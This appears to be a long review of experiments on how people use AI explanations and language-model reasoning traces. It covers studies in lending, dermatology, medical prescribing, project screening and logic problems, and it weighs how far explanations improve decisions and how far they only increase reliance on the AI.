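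Other participants apparently saw this avoidance as a moral choice. Under the plan, they could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision. According to Altiorem, penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the rating.

But the bonus explains only a small part of the skipping. If about 55% of people skipped the explanation overall, and the two groups were the same size with a 10-point gap between them, then about 60% of those paid on repayment skipped it, and so did about 50% of those with no financial reason to avoid it. Some people in the second group may also have wanted to avoid an uncomfortable decision, but comparing the bonuses can't separate them from people who were just uninterested.

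### Undervaluing an explanation that would help

Chan's second experiment removed the fairness question and asked whether people recognise when an explanation would be useful. Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, planned it for 1,000 people. It worked as follows:

1. Participants had to guess whether a past loan applicant had repaid. They learned that an AI had rated the applicant as high risk, and that the applicant had a two-year gap in employment.
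2. They stated the most they would pay for an explanation naming the main reason for the rating. Chan used a bidding method designed to make an honest answer the best strategy.
3. They then received a free private note saying that the applicant had spent the gap on an accredited training programme. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost their job.
4. They stated again how much they would pay for the explanation.

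The note should make the explanation more valuable, because participants could learn the main reason for the rating only from the explanation. If the main reason was the gap, the AI had probably misjudged the applicant; otherwise, the note gave little cause to doubt the rating.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 70% of applicants with this rating default, whatever the reason for the rating. Before the note arrives, the best guess is always "default", so the explanation can't improve the guess. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the gap was the reason for the rating. If it was, an applicant who spent the gap in training has only a 30% chance of defaulting.

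| After the note | Best guess | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | Either | 50% |
| Explanation names the gap | Repaid | 70% |
| Explanation names something else | Defaulted | 70% |

The explanation now raises the chance of a correct guess by 20 percentage points, so if a correct guess earns $1, the explanation is worth 20 cents on average. Before, its only value was to satisfy curiosity.

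The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that participants' bids instead fell by 25.6% after the note. Bids rose, by 23.7%, only when participants had been walked through the logic. Chan calls the mistake a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that people didn't work out what they would do under each possible answer. They may have felt that the note had already settled the matter.

Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so some of the fall in bids could be due to fading curiosity. The order can't explain the whole result, because people who got the walk-through also bid in that order, and their bids rose. But the walk-through may have led people to think the explanation ought to be worth more, which would exaggerate the rise.

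This is a problem for the idea that people skip explanations because they have sensibly weighed the benefits against the time and effort. To do that, they need some idea of when an explanation would help. Chan's participants valued the explanation less just when they had learned something the AI didn't know, as experienced professionals often have.

### What paid participants can show about ordinary users

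Prolific participants have a reason to hurry because they earn money for finishing studies, but knowing that researchers are recording their answers and may check their attention could make them read more than they would outside a study. It is hard to say which effect is stronger. Chan's plan excluded people who failed attention or comprehension checks, so the 45% who asked for explanations came from a fairly careful group.

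The reading-time researchers considered whether online participants were unsuitable for their study. The participants don't seem to have been clicking at random, since they got 65.5% of cases right before seeing the AI's suggestion, and people in an earlier lab version got a little under 70% right.

The differences between randomised groups are probably more useful than the overall rates. Chan assigned the bonuses at random, so there is fairly strong evidence that the bonus changed what people wanted to see. The 45% figure depends much more on the details of the experiment, such as how the choice was worded and how long the explanation seemed likely to take, so it would be a poor forecast of how many chatbot users open a reasoning panel.

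The size of the bonus effect may not carry over to a real bank either. A loan officer's commission could be worth far more than a dollar, giving them a stronger reason to skip the explanation. But they might also have to justify the decision to a manager or regulator, and not knowing the AI's reasons could then count against them.

Most of these experiments also lasted a single session and used problems the researchers had chosen. Regular users have time to form habits, and the students' attention to the tutoring explanations had already dropped after a few hints. Regular users also bring their own questions, often because they don't know the answer. In the student drop-out task, people read less when the AI confirmed what they already thought. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have no first answer to confirm, and the experiment can't show whether that person would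 read more carefully or just accept the reply.

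## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Even when people read an explanation, it may not improve their decisions. Experiments usually give some participants an AI's recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with an explanation, then compare how often each group is right. In most of the experiments below, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, including when it was wrong. Whether this improves decisions overall depends on how accurate the AI is and how accurate the person would have been without the explanation.

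### A flaw in the early evidence

By 2020, several experiments had found that people did better with an AI that explained its answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) re-examined eight of these results and found that in every one the AI would have done better without the person. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone got 87.0%. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their score, even an explanation that doesn't help them judge which answers to trust.

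Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by picking questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written justification for the answer to the logic question.

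People and AI together did better than either one alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not detectably improve on the confidence score. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In a pilot with beer reviews, the researchers highlighted words that counted against the AI's answer as well as words that supported it. This made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but overall accuracy was lower than when only the supporting words were highlighted. In the main study, they showed the case for the alternative answer only when the AI was unsure, and this didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

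### Four ways to explain a skin diagnosis

Language models can now easily produce a fluent written explanation for almost any answer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such explanations with three older formats. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, but the figures here come from the preprint.

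In the first experiment, 623 people with no medical background judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Each person got one of the four formats at random and judged every photograph both with and without the AI. The table gives the change in accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points.

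| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the areas that mattered | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats rank in the same order in all three columns. Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations did best overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the confidence score, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong, so they would have done worse than the score overall if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time.

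The differences between formats are less certain than they appear in the table. The extra harm from written explanations was barely statistically significant (p = 0.035), and a direct comparison of final accuracy found no significant difference between the four formats.

The written explanations came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. They rarely contained invented symptoms, but more often described an ambiguous feature in the terms doctors use for melanoma. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for cancer, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A dermatologist would know how much weight to give that, but most other people wouldn't. Participants also tended to follow the AI's right answers when dermatologists had rated the written explanations as poor, so they evidently weren't judging the AI by the quality of its reasons.

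Most of the improvement in accuracy came from people correctly recognising harmless moles. The accuracy figures count a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally, even though a missed melanoma can be fatal and a false alarm may lead only to a visit to the doctor.

### Did expertise protect the doctors?

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and its help raised this by about 21 percentage points. Written explanations produced the smallest gain (17.7 points) and the confidence score alone the largest (25.8), though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Wrong advice in any format had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy.

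The researchers conclude that expertise helped the doctors resist the AI's errors. That may be right, but the task could hardly have shown otherwise, because only 11.5% of the doctors' diagnoses were right to begin with. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway can follow a wrong suggestion without scoring worse.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more useful. A larger share of the students than of the doctors got no diagnosis right when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues call such people deferential, but the task was hard, and some of them may not have known the answer. The share among doctors was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own first diagnosis than when they saw them afterwards.

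Other evidence suggests that expertise isn't enough to catch bad AI advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, in which clinicians failed to do so even when they could see an explanation of the model's logic.

### How accurate the AI has to be

If explanations help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, the two effects should balance at some level of AI accuracy. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the numbers for a rough estimate of that level.

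They ran an experiment with 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, who made 3,855 decisions. It worked as follows:

1. The student read a case and spread 100 percentage points across five possible drugs, according to how likely each was to be the right one.
2. The student predicted how much the AI's advice would sharpen that judgement.
3. The student saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which was right on 73.4% of the questions. About half the students also got a written explanation.
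4. The student spread the 100 points again.

Explanations raised students' accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. Accuracy here means the share of points a student put on the right drug, so it can change even if the student would still prescribe the same one.

Let a be the AI's accuracy, g the gain from explanations when it is right and h the loss when it is wrong. Then

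average effect = a × g − (1 − a) × h

which is zero when a = h / (g + h). The students' results put this break-even accuracy at 4.9 / 11.2, or about 44%. Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated version of the same paper, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which puts it at about 52%.

| AI accuracy | Effect with +6.3 and −4.9 | Effect with +4.3 and −4.6 |
|---|---|---|
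| 40% | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| 73.4% (as in the experiment) | +3.3 | +1.9 |
| 80% | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| 95% | +5.7 | +3.9 |

The first set of figures is probably more reliable, because it gives the overall gain of 3.3 points that the 2025 version reports. The undated version reports an overall gain of 3.2 points, which doesn't follow from its own figures.

On either set, explanations look worthwhile for any reasonably accurate AI. But the calculation holds g and h constant as the AI improves, and they probably change. People who know that an AI is right 95% of the time may accept nearly all its answers without an explanation, so explanations would add little. The students already put 87.4% of their points on the right drug when the AI recommended it without giving reasons. A better AI would also make different mistakes, perhaps ones that are harder for users to spot.

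The effects also depend on what the user thought beforehand. Khanna and colleagues split the results by whether the student's first choice was right:

| Student's first choice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.6 | −14.4 |
| Wrong | +13.9 | −1.3 |

The explanations had little effect when the student and the AI were both right or both wrong. When they disagreed, the explanations moved students about 14 points further towards the AI's answer, whether the student or the AI was right.

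This means the user's own accuracy matters as much as the AI's. With this AI, a student whose first choices were all wrong would gain 9.9 points on average from explanations (0.734 × 13.9 − 0.266 × 1.3), and one whose first choices were all right would lose 3.4. A student who was right about 74% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI, would break even. If an explanation only pulls people towards the AI's answer, it will help people who are less accurate than the AI and harm people who are more accurate. It would make no difference on average when the person and the AI are equally accurate, as Bansal and colleagues found.

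In an exploratory analysis by Khanna and colleagues, competent but unsure students gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. At this AI's accuracy, that averages to a loss of about 0.7 points.

Other experiments suggest that the gain from correct explanations and the loss from misleading ones vary a lot. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If the gain was zero, no AI would be accurate enough for explanations to improve decisions overall, though a trial of this size could have missed a modest gain.

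### Showing the AI's uncertainty

In the Wuhan experiment, half the students saw a single recommended drug and half saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and by 6.6 points with probabilities. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty made explanations more harmful, perhaps because a persuasive explanation resolved doubts that the probabilities had raised.

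The evidence for this is weak. The two losses differ by 3.5 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.2, so the difference could well be due to chance. The group averages also suggest that showing probabilities helped somewhat. When the AI was wrong, students who saw both probabilities and an explanation put 11.6% of their points on the right drug. Those who saw a single recommendation put 10.4% on it without an explanation and 7.3% with one. Explanations seem to have undone part of the benefit of showing uncertainty, but probably not all of it. Part of that benefit may just come from seeing a second option, which was sometimes the right one.

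### When there is no answer key

Many real decisions have no agreed right answer. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, receives many applications and let researchers run an experiment on part of the screening. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decide which of 48 health projects should go through to the next round. Screeners worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. They made 3,002 screening decisions in total, according to *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025).

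With either kind of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a project. The rationale made no detectable difference when the AI's grounds were objective, meaning facts a screener could look up. When the grounds were a matter of opinion, and so harder to check, screeners followed the AI 12 points more often if it gave a rationale. The pattern was the same for experts and volunteers.

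In a newer paper from the project, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports that recommendations alone improved screeners' decisions, while rationales made screeners more compliant without improving their decisions. With a rationale, screeners were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including some that were wrong, and they overruled the AI less often when it had made a mistake.

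In this study, a rejection counts as "wrong" if an independent expert panel disagreed with it. The panel may have misjudged some projects, since nobody yet knows which would have succeeded. But the finding that rationales increased compliance doesn't depend on the panel's judgments.

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejecting a project were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale. Closer reading may have helped them find faults, or they may have already disagreed with the AI and been looking for a reason to overrule it.

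### Explanations that didn't simply persuade

Explanations don't always increase acceptance of AI advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, participants welcomed the explanations, and four linked them to greater willingness to act on the AI's advice. But the explanations had no significant effect on how much of the advice participants accepted or on their confidence. People's opinions of an explanation therefore don't reliably show how it affects their decisions.

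An explanation can also make people overrule an AI more often without making them better at judging when to do so. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule it when the explanation highlighted words like "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others, which is consistent with Fok and Weld's warning that an AI can be right for a bad reason.

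*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better outcome for parole decisions. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and explanations, which let them control how biased the advice was and in which direction. Real explanations may not reveal bias so clearly.

### What the successful explanations had in common

Explanations have helped most clearly when users could compare them with something else. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with an AI's help. Written explanations alone led to overreliance. The most useful format combined the text with a heat map, perhaps because the map showed users where on the X-ray to look for what the text described. Even when the AI was right, explanations could do harm if they contained a lot of incorrect information.

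Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several formats for explaining a language model's diagnoses to physicians, including specialist radiologists. Step-by-step explanations worked best, with diagnostic accuracy 7.2% higher than with no explanation (p = 0.040) and 9.7% higher than with a list of alternative diagnoses (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. The study used written cases in a controlled setting, and the evidence for the improvement over no explanation is only modestly strong.

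The format of an explanation can also matter outside medicine. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) studies software that forecasts how a business process will turn out. Counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the forecast to be different, improved people's performance, but people found them less satisfying and harder to understand than explanations in the form of rules. Explanations that listed the most important factors seemed to make people agree less with an inaccurate AI.

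In each of these medical cases, readers had the knowledge to recognise a bad step and evidence of their own to test it against. Explanations can also help when they complement something the reader privately knows, and in Chan's second experiment such explanations improved accuracy. Explanations seem to help most when readers have both expertise and content they can check. Training didn't help the clinicians in the Michigan study catch the AI's errors. The lay people in the skin experiment could see the photograph, but didn't know what a suspicious mole looks like.

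### When ignoring the explanation is the better policy

The lay people in the skin experiment and the students in Wuhan would both have scored higher if they had accepted everything the AI said. The lay participants would have scored 83.3% on the skin photographs, but those with written explanations reached roughly 77%. The students would have averaged 73.4% if they had put all their points on GPT-4o's recommendation, compared with 72.1% for the best of the four groups. Explanations raised scores in these two experiments mainly by bringing people closer to accepting everything the AI said.

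People who know that the AI is more accurate than they are, but can't check its reasons, may therefore do best to accept its answer and skip the explanation. They save reading time and, on average, lose nothing. People who are at least as accurate as the AI also have reason to skip the explanation, because a persuasive one may lead them to abandon a right answer. They would do better to settle on their own view and recheck the evidence when the AI disagrees.

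This policy can fail if users misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI, or if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Someone with a changing mole shouldn't accept an AI's reassurance just because the AI is usually right, and reading a long explanation wouldn't make accepting it safer.

Designers could instead show explanations selectively. Khanna and colleagues used their data to estimate the value of several policies, but did not test them in trials. They estimated that showing explanations only when the AI was unusually confident was worth about a third more than always showing them, and that showing them only to less competent users was worth about 42% more. Their dollar values look unreliable. They assume 500 million diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error, which at a gain of 3.3 points would come to about $180 billion, but they value always showing explanations at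 $1.82 billion.

Users who skip every explanation also miss those that quote a source or mark the relevant part of an image, which they may be able to check in seconds. Users have to open a few explanations to find out which kind a product gives them.

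## Experiments on showing people a language model's reasoning

Language models can write pages of reasoning for a single answer, so companies must decide how much of it to show. Researchers have compared full reasoning traces and summaries with the answer alone, and with reasoning laid out as a plan or a list of subproblems. Reasoning text can raise people's trust in the AI, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps them judge its answers.

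### Answer only, full trace or summary

Fernandes and colleagues recruited 559 people in the US to solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the law school entrance test. Participants had to consult an AI at least once per problem, in a chat window next to it, and could then ask as many questions as they liked. The researchers had picked problems so that the AI was right on five of the ten. Someone who copied all its answers would therefore have scored about 5.

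One group saw only the AI's answers. A second group saw the full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer. A third group saw a short summary of the reasoning with the answer.

| Average per person | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
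| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning trace solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer, and a summary of the reasoning made no detectable difference. The researchers had predicted that both would improve scores. Both the trace and the summary raised trust. Scores in the full-trace group were also the closest to the AI's own score of 5, perhaps because people in that group followed the AI more often.

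People in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, but those shown the full trace had solved fewer, so they overestimated their scores by more. The researchers offered a £0.40 bonus for an accurate estimate, but within each group people's estimates had almost no relation to their scores (correlations of 0.10 or less).

### Confidence and the Brier score

Participants also rated how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. The Brier score treats such a rating as a forecast of being right and measures how far off it was:

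Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A person who is 90% confident scores 0.01 if they are right and 0.81 if they are wrong, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25, however many answers they get right.

All three group averages in the table are worse than 0.25, the score a participant would get by leaving the slider in the middle for all ten problems.

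Overconfidence accounts for most of this. Average confidence was between 81% and 83% in every group, but people got only 55% to 62% of the problems right. Someone who reported 81% confidence on every problem and got 55% right would have a Brier score of about 0.32, close to the full-trace group's 0.342. Someone who reported 62% confidence on every problem and got 62% right would score about 0.24.

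People were about 5 to 7 percentage points more confident on problems they got right than on problems they got wrong. This gap didn't differ detectably between the groups, so the reasoning text apparently didn't help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Was the length of the trace to blame?

The full-trace group differed from the other two in the model it used as well as the amount of text it saw. The other groups used OpenAI's GPT-5, which provides only summaries of its reasoning. The full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that shows all of its reasoning. Both models had solved five of the ten problems correctly beforehand, but one may have written more persuasively or handled follow-up questions better.

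The full-trace group was also the only one that had to click a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues meant the button to make people think first, so they argue that the true harm from the trace is probably no smaller than their estimate. That is plausible, but the button may have had other effects. For example, some people might have skipped it and relied on a trace they had misread.

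Comparing the summary group with the answer-only group is safer, since both used GPT-5. The summary raised trust by 0.22 points on the five-point scale (p = 0.011) and made the chatbot more interesting and enjoyable to use, but it did not improve scores. The summary group took 59 minutes on average to finish the study, compared with 43 for the answer-only group. Reading the summaries explains only part of the difference, because the summary group also answered extra questions about the reasoning after each problem.

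In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Fernandes and colleagues suggested that a full trace might do harm by overloading people, by giving them a false sense of understanding through its smooth prose, or by steering them towards the AI's conclusion before they had reached their own. The final results don't favour overload, since all three groups reported a similar workload. People who enjoyed the chatbot more tended to overestimate their scores more, which fits the idea about smooth prose. But this is only indirect evidence, because the researchers didn't vary how smoothly the text read.

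They also present their results as evidence against the cost-benefit account, which they take to predict that effortful explanations will reduce overreliance. This seems to misread the account, which predicts a benefit only when an explanation makes an answer easier to check. On that account, a long trace that people struggle to use should not reduce overreliance.

Participants' own descriptions suggest that few used the reasoning to check the AI. In the full-trace group, 35% said they had mostly taken their answers from the AI, and 31% had let the trace guide them through the problem. Only 21% had worked out an answer first and then compared it with the AI's reasoning. Another 10% found the trace a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it.

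In the summary group, 29% compared the reasoning with their own answer and 28% mostly accepted the AI's answers. These rates are slightly better than the full-trace group's, but the differences could be due to chance. People's reports of their own diligence may also be unreliable. Those who said they did more to plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others.

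### When readers can't solve the problem themselves

In the LSAT experiment, people's scores depended on their own reasoning as well as on how they used the AI's. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of the text by using problems that most participants couldn't solve. The participants were 125 high school graduates, and the problems were maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were right, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

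Five groups of 25 participants saw answers from the same model, DeepSeek R1. Using one model for every group avoids the main confound in the LSAT experiment. Some participants saw R1's full reasoning trace or a summary of it. Others saw an explanation that a second model wrote afterwards, which argued either only for the answer or both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
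|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but accepted wrong answers at the same rate. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was at least as large with the trace as with the two-sided explanation, which the paper recommends. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right.

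The paper's measure of false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47%, for people who saw no explanation. It was 42% with the full trace and 41% with the two-sided explanation.

The conclusion fits the one-sided explanation better, since people who saw it accepted more answers, both correct and wrong. But the figures are rough, because each percentage rests on about 100 judgements. The main text reports no significance tests, and the two-sided explanation's apparent advantage on wrong answers, 46.9% against 54.2%, could easily be due to chance.

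The full trace therefore looks harmful in one experiment and mildly helpful in the other. The change of model in the LSAT experiment may explain this. A trace may also do harm when it replaces reasoning that people could have done well themselves. Participants in the LSAT experiment could solve many of the problems, while those given the entrance exam could do little of the reasoning on their own.

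Participants' opinions of the text were a poor guide to its value. They said in only 56.5% of cases that the full trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, the lowest figure for any format. The one-sided explanation got the highest, 83%, although a different model had written it after the AI had answered.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% were correct. A trace that makes little sense to a reader may be a sign that the answer is wrong, since most of the answers that came with such traces were.

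### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

Reasoning of similar length can also be laid out in different ways. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six layouts with 50 participants recruited from university classes. GPT-5 produced all the text. The problems covered school arithmetic, factual questions that combine several sources, and logic puzzles. The researchers kept only the problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every layout.

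They then added an error to some of the texts, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and had to pick the faulty step or say there was none. Later, participants rated how much they would rely on each format for a real decision and voted for the one they found most helpful overall.

| Format | Noticed an error | Picked the right step | False alarms | Reliance (1 to 5) | Votes |
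|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3.32 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 4.04 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 3.88 | 13 |
| Series of subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 3.52 | 11 |
| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 3.54 | 7 |

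The other five participants saw no difference between the formats. The column for picking the right step leaves out people who suspected an error but couldn't say where it was.

People noticed planted errors in 92% to 96% of cases, whatever the format, but the formats differed in how well people could find the faulty step. With plain text, 95% of those who picked a step picked the right one, compared with 57% for a plan followed by a solution. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.004 on an exact test of these counts), though it is one of many comparisons the table allows. A plan may give readers more steps to suspect, because the same idea appears in both the plan and the solution.

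Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems but check plain text better. The evidence that people check plans less well is fairly good. People found the faulty step almost as often with subproblems (90%) as with plain text, so structure itself doesn't seem to be the problem. False alarms were more common with both structured formats, but only five people raised them in each, compared with two for plain text.

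The overall preference for plans is also slight, at 13 votes to 11. The mismatch is clearer in the votes on which format made participants feel most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning. Plans got 16 votes, subproblems 15, and plain text only 4. Yet participants also voted plain text the clearest way to see how a problem was solved and the easiest format for detecting errors, so they did recognize its advantages.

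Plain text also had the highest reliance score. That reliance may be justified, since plain text was easy to check, but reasoning text of any kind seemed to make people less inclined to verify the answer. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify it) to 5 (wouldn't), the direct answer averaged 1.84, plain text 2.44 and plans 2.64, so people still leaned towards checking in every case.

The high detection rates probably overstate what ordinary users would catch. The participants were looking for errors, and they saw the same problem six times. Anyone who had read a correct version could spot a planted error because the two versions differed. A chatbot user normally sees only one version and has no reason to suspect it.

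### Errors that readers miss

People caught far fewer errors when they had only one text to read. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a single picture and story, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and its reasoning for that verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a planted flaw. Participants said whether they saw a factual or logical error.

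| Planted flaw | Share who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Missing steps were by far the hardest flaw to notice, because a reader has to realise what ought to be there. They were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the ordinary output of six AI models that interpret images. This could be a problem for reasoning summaries, which omit parts of the reasoning by design. If the omitted part is the weak one, few readers are likely to notice.

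Park and colleagues found that people trusted an AI's reasoning less when it was flawed. Average trust was 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning, 2.86 when a step was missing and 2.22 when the AI had invented a detail. But trust also rose and fell with agreement (a correlation of 0.82), and the researchers stress that people trusted flawed reasoning when they agreed with the verdict.

Wording also mattered. Confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds that someone would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but had no detectable effect on trust. Only asking people how much they trusted the AI would therefore have missed the effect. The 39% estimate seems to include people who read sound reasoning, so part of the drop may come from fewer people reporting errors that weren't there.

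The content of the displayed thoughts can also change people's impressions of an AI. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that showed emotionally supportive thoughts, thoughts that stressed expertise, or no thoughts. How much they trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it differed between the versions. Such conversations usually have no right answer to check, so visible thinking may mainly affect how the chatbot comes across.

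A reader who finds no errors in a trace can still misunderstand how its steps are connected. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 graduates and traces from two models solving simple maths problems. They deleted one sentence from a trace, had the model continue from the edited text, and checked whether the next sentence changed. Participants then tried to pick which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if deleted.

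Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. In one example, a sentence saying that each sprint is 60 metres depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", rather than on the earlier sentence giving that distance, which would be a natural guess.

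The test is demanding. Without that remark, the model's next sentence began with a question about what to find first, and the model may have stated the distance soon after. Levy and colleagues would count this as a change even if the rest of the solution stayed the same. Their result is a reason to doubt that people can infer a model's process from its trace, but it doesn't show that people would misjudge the answer.

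### Length, layout and the closed panel

Testing whether length matters would require showing people the same model's trace either in full or in summary, with everything else the same. Palod and colleagues came close, and their full trace did slightly better than the summary at helping people separate right answers from wrong ones. But with 25 people in each group, the difference is too small to be conclusive. The LSAT experiment was much larger but also changed the model and added the button. So there is no good evidence yet that a shorter text makes people check more carefully, although it does save them reading time.

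The case is stronger for a layout that states each claim once, in the order that leads to the answer. Readers shown plain steps or subproblems could usually say which step was wrong, and people need to know that to fix an answer or ask the AI about it. But this helps only with errors visible in the text, and none of the layouts Lim and colleagues tried was designed to reveal a missing step.

These results are hard to apply to chatbots because the researchers showed people the reasoning without their having to open it. Fernandes and colleagues left out ChatGPT's usual drop-down panel to keep their design simple. Users who choose to open a panel may already doubt the answer, and may read more critically than people who see the text every time. Other users might never open it. Some participants in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), which tested a display that lets people edit a model's reasoning,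 saw no need to look at the steps.

A trial could randomly assign people to a closed panel, an open panel or no panel, and plant errors that the reasoning would reveal. It could then measure who opens the panel and whether opening it helps. The nearest evidence so far is the comparison between GPT-5's answers with and without a summary. People who had no summary solved as many problems as people who had one, so users who leave the panel closed on similar problems may lose very little.

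## Experiments with interfaces designed to make people engage

Designers have tried two ways of getting people to check an AI's answer. One is to make users think before they can accept it, which can reduce overreliance but hasn't clearly led to better decisions overall. The other is to make the AI's reasoning easier to inspect. This helps people follow what a model wrote, but work on prototypes hasn't yet shown that it helps them catch errors.

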